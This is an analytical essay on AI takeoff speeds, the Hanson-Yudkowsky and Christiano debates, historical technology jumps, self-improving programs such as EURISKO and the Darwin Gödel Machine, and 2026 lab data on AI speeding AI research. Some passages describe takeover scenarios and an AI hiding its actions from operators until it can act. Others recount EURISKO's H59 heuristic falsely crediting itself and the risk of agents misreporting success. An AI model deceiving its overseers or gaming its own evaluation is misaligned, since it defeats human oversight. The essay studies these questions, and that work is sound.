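AI progress can be rapid and still visible in advance. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is almost level with its neighbours but the slope is too steep to ski safely. People in this scenario would have some warning, because they would see AI take on a third of jobs before it took on half, but four years might still be too short for a legislature to respond.

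The usual labels for takeoff speed don't help much, because people use them differently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, reports that Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Davidson's four years would be moderate on this scale, yet many people call that kind of scenario slow.

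An explosion is *local* if one project's improvements mostly feed into its own next system, so that its lead over other projects grows. It is *distributed* if improvements spread through sale, publication and imitation, so that many projects speed up together. A distributed explosion could be as fast as a local one. If every laboratory could buy the same excellent AI programmer on the same day, they would all speed up and none would gain a lead.

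### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about runaway computing as early as 1996, and later argued about local explosions on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. MIRI published the exchange as a 730-page e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which "foom" means a sudden local explosion. In the scenario that Haggstrom (2013) attributes to Yudkowsky, an AI better than people at building AI creates a smarter one. The process escalates, and perhaps within weeks or even hours an AI is capable of taking over the world.

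Yudkowsky argues from evolution that a small change in design can bring a huge and very general gain in ability. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a later discussion, contains a clear version of the argument. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, and natural selection didn't add very many genes between the two species. The human brain evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but it could also master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant.

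He also argues that recursive self-improvement has no real precedent. People have improved their tools and institutions, but they can't read their own source code, copy themselves and experiment on the copies. An AI could, and each successful experiment would improve the AI that runs the next one.

Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and that each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and then to the railway. No single workshop produced most of the Industrial Revolution. An AI project that relied on its own discoveries would have to advance faster than a world of projects that bought, sold and copied one another's discoveries.

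The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. A post on Econlib supports Hanson's view that superintelligence would arrive gradually and without a dramatic advantage for whoever built it first, but calls it surprising that he found superintelligence plausible at all. Hanson also accepted that machines might make the economy grow far faster. They disagreed about whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights or many small ones, and about how easily one project can use another's improvements. If only a few insights are needed, one team might find the last of them by itself, but if thousands are needed, any team will have to use other people's.

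Each historical analogy leaves out the factor that the other side considers decisive. Chimpanzees had no way to copy the human brain, so human evolution can't show what happens when rivals can buy a new technology or hire its designers. The Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to what happens when an invention takes over the work of inventing, because steam engines didn't design better steam engines.

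By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had refuted Hanson. He cited the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and did so far better than specialists expected. GPT-3 is the best example, because one training method gave a single system some ability at a very wide range of tasks, and Hanson had expected progress to be more specialised. But none of the three used its abilities to build a better successor, so they provide much less evidence about whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

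### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more testable definition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. He still considers an intelligence explosion very likely, and uses "slow" only to describe how much AI changes the world before the most explosive phase.

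He argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be easier to build and almost as useful, so he expects someone to build and sell it first. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum should have been enough to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and six months of enormous profits would have justified the expense. The world could go straight from ordinary growth to an explosion only if investors missed this opportunity.

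*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that gradual progress in AI can look sudden in economic statistics, because AI starts as such a small part of the economy. Imagine that the AI part grows steadily, tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy stays at 100 units. When the AI part reaches 12.5 units, total output is 112.5. A year later the AI part is 125 and the total is 225, so output has doubled in a year after growing only 12.5% over the previous four. This is awkward for Christiano's definition, which would not count the change as a slow takeoff even though anyone watching the AI industry could have seen it coming for years.

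### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then argued about it. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect or would arrive years earlier rather than days or hours. He said that Fermi's reactor also had a nearly critical predecessor, which was the same reactor an hour earlier. He also could not think of an earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value.

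One of his better examples concerns deception. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. An AI that could hide everything might act at once. A small improvement in ability would then change the AI's behaviour completely, and nothing in its earlier behaviour would warn the operators. The example assumes that the AI wants something its operators would forbid, which needs a separate argument.

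He also rejected world output as a measure. He said that designing a vaccine already took about a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Governments could raise output enormously by allowing more migration and housing, but choose not to. He expected regulation to hold back weaker AI in the same way, so growth would stay close to its usual rate until a system powerful enough to bypass the regulators ended the world. If he is right, Christiano's four-year doubling could fail to appear even if the technology improved gradually.

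Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, pointing to the gap between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The comparison is only half convincing, because that small difference does decide whether the reaction dies out or grows, but growth just above the threshold can be slow, as it was in Fermi's reactor.

Christiano's most persuasive answer was that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, which at present rates means doublings that take something like a year. He and Yudkowsky discussed a case in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again after six months and again after three. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. He compared AI with human culture, which overtook genetic evolution when it became equally fast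 rather than when it was already infinitely faster.

This reasoning works if AI's contribution grows smoothly. Christiano admitted that it would fail if people refused to use AI in research, or were unable to, until it was already very capable. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely in that case. This could happen if a safety rule kept AI out of research for years and then lapsed, or if only people could do one step of the research until an AI suddenly learned it.

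Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and expected coding to become much faster well before any intelligence explosion. Coding assistants have improved in steps since 2021, but Yudkowsky had said that earlier, weaker systems like these were compatible with his view.

In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by roughly two to one.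 This modest update concerns the speed of progress before a takeoff, which both men had underestimated.

### How often technologies jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appealed to history, but they chose different examples. AI Impacts collected cases more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, chose measures of performance that might show it, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, which the study counts as a jump of 95 years.

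The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Many of these were in noisy or sparse data where a jump means little. They found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a hundred years ahead, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, per unit weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. It's much less clear that they made explosive power any cheaper. The size of the advance also depends on the measure for the first transatlantic telegraph cable. It carried short messages far faster than a ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over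 about 1,400 words.

Several jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903 but didn't have the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919. They then made the crossing about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, more than three centuries ahead of the trend. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. A rocket has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all, so anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. These changes were fairly predictable from the progress of the new technology, even though they were abrupt in the record for crossing the ocean. An AI that improves steadily but can't yet complete a whole research project might follow the same pattern.

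Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the trend line used for comparison. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of warships had been following a steeper curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships then stopped following the curve, and by many measures nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will therefore see fewer jumps in the same data than someone who expects steady growth.

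The study gives some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying to improve. Grace found more jumps in incidental features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image recognition contest, contained no jump of more than ten years, though Grace cautions that two trends is a small sample.

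AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 2% over twenty years. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. If AI makes many decades' worth of progress in a few years, the share of progress is a better guide than the rate per year, and it makes a jump look considerably more likely.

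Either figure suggests that jumps are neither the normal course of technology nor so rare that they practically never happen. Neither applies directly to a machine that designs its successor, because none of the technologies in the study could do that. Grace also noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

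### Drexler's many tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how many projects would take part in an explosion. Drexler has questioned whether even one project would need a single self-improving machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. AI research consists of tasks such as designing networks, preparing data and testing results, and specialised systems can take over these tasks one by one. Better tools then speed up the development of the next ones. In a 2025 essay on recursive improvement, he again argues that many specialised tools can automate AI research without any agent that modifies itself.

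This differs less from Drexler's position in the 1980s than it may seem, because his automated engineers were already design tools that didn't need to think like people. The bigger difference is that his earlier loop ran partly through molecular assemblers, while the newer one can run on ordinary chips.

A loop made of many tools could accelerate as sharply as one enormous system, because the equation for research growth works the same way whether the research comes from one system or a million small ones. One company could also own all the tools, so the explosion would not have to be distributed. Drexler mainly argues that separate tools are easier to control, because people can inspect and replace them more easily than they can a single agent that pursues its own goals.

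Yudkowsky's 2021 argument about brains is a serious reply to Drexler, although Yudkowsky wasn't addressing him. If a small change in design can produce ability across a very wide range of tasks, someone who assembles specialised tools may lose to someone who finds the general design. Recent AI partly supports Yudkowsky, since developers now use the same general model for programming, writing and planning experiments. But they also run many copies of it, give each a limited task, and check the work with tests and human reviewers. That arrangement is fairly close to Drexler's, though its parts are less specialised than he expected. It would no longer resemble his if developers removed the reviewers to save time.

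### What a lead is worth

If Hanson is right, developers should stay close together, because ideas and staff move between them. Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which fits this prediction well but is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that those five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Two systems of rather different ability could therefore easily have got the same score.

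Several companies still compete at the frontier in 2026. The best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones but remain competitive. Hanson would expect this, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who could say that nobody has yet crossed the threshold.

The same lead in months also becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. If a follower stays three months behind and capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about eight thousand times. For an open model that trails by a year, the gap is a factor of two when capability doubles every year and about four thousand when it doubles every month.

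A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could still become local. Suppose two projects both follow his example of doublings in six months, then three, and so on, but one starts six months after the other. The leader's next three doublings take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, so it completes all three before the follower has finished its first. The follower could stay close only by copying the leader faster, and a leader who understood this would have a strong reason to stop publishing, guard its systems and delay selling its best model.

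Secrecy would also make the gap between developers hard to measure. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, and both models that won gold in 2025 were experimental. Comparisons of commercial products can show developers as equal even when one of them has a much better system it hasn't released.

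## Programs that have improved programs

A few computer programs can redesign themselves within limits, unlike the ships, aeroplanes and weapons in the AI Impacts study. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1970s, and they are small tests of Good's loop. The important details of each are what the program could change, who judged the changes, and whether one improvement made the next easier to find.

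### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, wrote a program called AM that invented mathematical concepts. It used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. AM found the prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped producing useful ideas. Lenat decided that it needed new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached, so he wrote a second program, EURISKO, to produce them. Drexler later took EURISKO as a sign that design software could learn.

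EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could rewrite another. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a rule that recommended generalising anything that had often worked. The program applied this rule to a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never truly was. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. It tried these out cautiously, recorded how they performed, and kept two. This was a modest but real case of a program improving how it improved itself.

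EURISKO's best-known success was winning the 1981 national tournament of a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat and his colleagues entered by hand 146 concepts describing the game. EURISKO varied its fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided later variations. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. Most players brought about 20 large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and destroyed about 5, which left it with 81 ships against 15.

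The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of its old designs were now illegal, but most of the general rules of thumb it had learned in the first round still helped, including one that favoured designs just short of an extreme.

Lenat evaluated the heuristics himself, although a simulator scored the fleets. Every morning he read the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO about 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. This split is only his impression, but he was well placed to judge.

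Lenat also had to stop the program from cheating. A heuristic called H59 quickly rose to almost the highest possible value, and at first he could not see why. Whenever a new conjecture scored well, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Any safeguard would have been more code that the heuristics could rewrite, so he finally made a small part of the program impossible for them to change. EURISKO could in principle also edit the code that controlled its overall behaviour, but Lenat reports that this "always resulted in bugs".

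### Why the ideas ran out

Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded largely by luck. It worked by editing short pieces of Lisp, the language he had written it in. For example, its definition of a set of sets was a few lines of code checking that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits like this often produced a useful concept. But as AM built on its own results, the definitions grew to half a page, and small edits rarely produced anything worthwhile.

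The same method worked even worse on heuristics, because some of them contained more than a page of code. Over six years, Lenat broke them into small labelled pieces, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO's edits regularly produced good heuristics only after this change. The program helped by inventing about one new kind of label for every seven heuristics it found, but people did much of the work.

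Lenat concluded that a discovery program needs a suitable way of representing knowledge even more than new heuristics. He and John Seely Brown returned to the question in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who cites that paper, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

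Ken Haase of MIT attempted one by rebuilding parts of both programs. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he concluded that a discovery program stalls unless the process that produces its concepts can also use them as raw material. He called this requirement *closure*.

AM's work on prime numbers met the requirement. AM found that some numbers have exactly two factors and defined them as a new concept, the primes. Another heuristic could then restrict addition to primes, which led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

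Lenat's program AM reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which took lists of the same size and replaced every element with the same symbol, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat recognised these strings as numbers, and AM went on to arithmetic. This was AM's most important discovery, but CANONIZE never worked again, because it could handle only a few kinds of difference between lists and a row of identical symbols had none of them.

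Haase thought that heuristics like CANONIZE contributed significantly to AM's failure. This fits well with Lenat's explanation, since a long definition may still be usable in principle but become increasingly hard to edit. Outsiders could hardly check either account because Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how the code was found in public archives, and anyone can now run the copy in seveno4's *EURISKO*.

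### A machine that waits for proof

EURISKO needed Lenat because it could not reliably distinguish good changes from bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, avoids this problem in theory by changing itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

As *Gödel Machines* describes it, the machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a *proof searcher*. The searcher works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete initial code and its *utility function*, which measures success. It tests one proof technique after another until it proves, for some specific rewrite, that

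expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine then makes the change, which may affect any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of this condition includes the chance of finding something better later, so Schmidhuber argues that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that is good in the short run but blocks a better one. This strong guarantee covers only what the machine can prove from its axioms. If the axioms are wrong about the world, the machine can make a bad change on the basis of a valid proof.

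A machine might well prove that one sorting routine always gives the same answers as another in fewer steps, because the result depends only on the code and the hardware. The effects of most changes to a modern AI system are harder to prove. Giving a language model a new tool for testing its code might help the model or confuse it, depending on how billions of trained numbers respond to the tool across a huge variety of tasks. No known set of axioms lets anyone prove which will happen, so a Gödel machine would go on running its original code.

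Schmidhuber's guarantee covers only changes whose usefulness is "provable at all". *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is true if it means that humans will not find a proof, but engineers constantly make changes whose value they can't prove, then test them and keep those that work. Nearly all progress in AI has come from such changes, which a Gödel machine would have rejected.

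### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. Their program consists of coding agents, each made of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agents can rewrite the Python code but not the model.

The process starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the agents had more precise editing tools and would try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

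On SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The second gain was almost a third smaller, probably in part because the system had selected the best agent for its score on those 50 tasks.

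Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Each agent modifies itself, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

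The third row is the most informative because the agents improved but the agent improving them did not. That version still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not require agents to get better at improving agents. The other 11 points are decent but not overwhelming evidence that better agents were also better at making agents, since on a test of 200 tasks chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points. The share of new agents that could still edit code is further evidence, at 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

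In the version without an archive, the loop made the agent worse. One bad modification produced an agent that was worse at modifying itself, and there was no earlier agent to go back to.

The clearest limit was the language model. The Polyglot agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini during testing. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 32.0% on the full set, slightly more than the best agent had scored with o3-mini after 80 rounds. The improved agent scored 33.3% with the same Claude model, so it lost nearly all of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models. That is convincing on SWE-bench, where the improved agent scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the original scored 19.0%, but not on Polyglot.

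The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents or the benchmark used to score them. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself, and they warn that optimizing for the score could introduce flaws the benchmark doesn't measure. A program that falsely reports success would be especially harmful in such a loop, because later agents would build on its mistakes. H59 made a similar false claim in EURISKO, and it was a person who noticed.

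A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still did worse than the leading commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs that people give it rather than its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. Because the evaluator is also a program, AlphaEvolve can test a great many candidates without human review, provided that someone has defined success correctly.

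Specifying the problem and how to score solutions can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months adjusting their experiments as they discovered constraints they had forgotten to state and scoring rules that misdirected AlphaEvolve. Lenat spent his mornings on similar work, but he corrected EURISKO's rules after the program had written them.

Some of AlphaEvolve's work bears on AI development. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication *kernels*, the small routines that do most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train language models, including the next one that AlphaEvolve runs on. This is a loop, but people have to train that model, and cheaper training doesn't by itself make the model better at finding kernels.

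Even if it did, small savings would take a long time to compound. Suppose each discovery cuts the cost of training by 1%, the first takes a year, and each saving shortens the search for the next by 1%. Halving the cost would then take 69 discoveries and about 50 years. This assumes that savings never get harder to find, which is generous, since the chip limits how fast a kernel can run. If discoveries arrived ten times as often, halving the cost would take about five years.

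AlphaEvolve's successors have so far come mainly from people. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program of the same kind, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Human researchers designed its search method, so its success is evidence that other groups can easily adopt the idea, not that AlphaEvolve can produce a better version of itself.

### One gain or a loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), its successor Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent can, and both have improved their performance in several fields. Improvements could therefore compound, because a better procedure can make the next modification. But higher scores do not show that this happened, since a single excellent edit would also raise them.

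Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, comes closer to measuring an agent's potential for further improvement. It is partly named after the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a *clade*, an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how it chooses which agents to modify by estimating how productive their whole clade will be, and not just how well each agent does on a test. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, as happened twice on the way to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent. Selecting for good descendants should make gains more likely to carry over, but even if a system does this well, each generation's improvement could still be smaller than the last.

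The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while it works on a programming problem. A tool that helps the agent finish the problem is a one-time gain, and it becomes part of a loop of self-improvement only if it also helps the agent build better tools.

If a program makes itself 20% better at finding improvements, one round is not enough to tell whether the gain was a one-off or whether every version can improve the next one by the same amount.

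Researchers could tell them apart by taking agents from several generations, giving each the same unimproved program and the same amount of computing, and comparing how much each one improves it. If the tenth generation beats the fifth by as much as the fifth beat the first, gains are carrying over. The experiment that kept the starting agent in charge of every modification is a first step, but it shows only that later agents were better at improving programs than the first one, not whether they were still getting better at the end.

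A self-improving program would probably also have to change its language model for its gains to compound for long, since the model set most of the limits in the Polyglot results. Zhang and colleagues expect that agents could eventually rewrite the scripts that train their models, but they left this out because training takes so much computing power.

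## How much AI now speeds AI research

Companies that train language models use their coding agents to help build the next model, a step the Darwin Gödel Machine left out. People still direct the work, and this loop matters for an intelligence explosion only to the extent that each model makes the next one arrive sooner or turn out better. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this in 2026, but most of the figures measure something other than the pace of progress.

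### From code to progress

Researchers can look for AI's contribution in several places:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of tasks that AI completes without help
- how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it
- the rate at which AI itself improves

A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI takes over all of it and does it instantly. The other 60% of the work takes as long as before, so the researcher gets 1.67 times as much done. Now suppose that labour has a third of the weight in research and compute has the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research effort then rises by a factor of 1.67^(1/3), or about 1.19. If algorithms improve 19% faster as a result, but half of all AI progress comes from bigger training runs, AI as a whole improves about 9%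 faster.

These measures can also miss some contributions. If an AI's advice leads a researcher to drop a doomed experiment, it may save a week of computing without adding anything to the code count.

### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Executives have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

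The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If Claude wrote four-fifths of the code in 2026, the remaining fifth was still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, yet people who had handed most of their coding to Claude were presumably not typing more than before. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes files that other software generated.

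Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had been putting off this kind of clean-up, so it didn't save four years of labour.

More code also means more to check, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they are merged. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website.

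On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude classified the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, which alone can change the success rate.

Anthropic's best-known estimate of researcher output comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, its coarse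 questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

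The size of these gains depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up in real training. The models can still be compared with each other because they all had the same task. The results show that AI has overtaken people at a kind of research that has a fixed goal and a quick automatic test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of research. Improvements to the efficiency of existing code are easier to check than new architectures, which are expensive to test.

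Choosing what to try next has no such test, so Anthropic built one. It deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked several Claude models what they would have done instead. A copy of Claude that knew how each session ended then compared the two choices. It rated Mythos Preview's choice better than the researcher's 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' choices better only about 20% of the time.

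Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration and leave out the 20%. The rise from 51% suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, although with 129 cases each figure typically varies by about four points by chance. Neither result shows that Claude chooses research directions better than the people it works with.

Chan and colleagues rely more on another figure. According to them, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads", and notes that its own models made the ratings. The share also depends on which tasks are counted. If agents do hundreds of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, their share rises even though no researcher finishes anything sooner.

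Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest gain so far. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't automated limits the total speed-up. Automating the first quarter of a job speeds it up by at most a third, while going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence about what nearly complete automation would do.

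### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

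OpenAI does give some evidence about shorter tasks. Its agents became more successful at most levels of difficulty between January and July. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Longer tasks presumably need at least as much help.

Use of the agents has grown very quickly. By mid-August the median researcher (counting everyone in the research organisation, including project managers) was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 days for every working day of human labour in the organisation, whereas before June they had worked less time than people.

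These figures measure research inputs, so they are weak evidence of research output. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress still adds a day to the total. OpenAI also finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. The number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August, but OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown significantly.

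Many OpenAI staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, and the company considers the data consistent with that. It doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to increase as much as the measures it reports, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's time.

An episode in August suggests that chips are already scarce. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved the chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Because they filled the chips so quickly, they probably already had experiments waiting, in which case faster coding mostly makes the queue longer. The substitute experiments may not have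 been worth much, however.

### Evidence from outside the companies

The best-known independent measurement is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real problems in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each problem whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the problems where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by about 20%.

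The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed enormously, and it may never have applied to people working on unfamiliar code. The more lasting result is that the developers underestimated how long they took with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they were, but the developers' error is a good reason to distrust polls that ask people to estimate their own gains.

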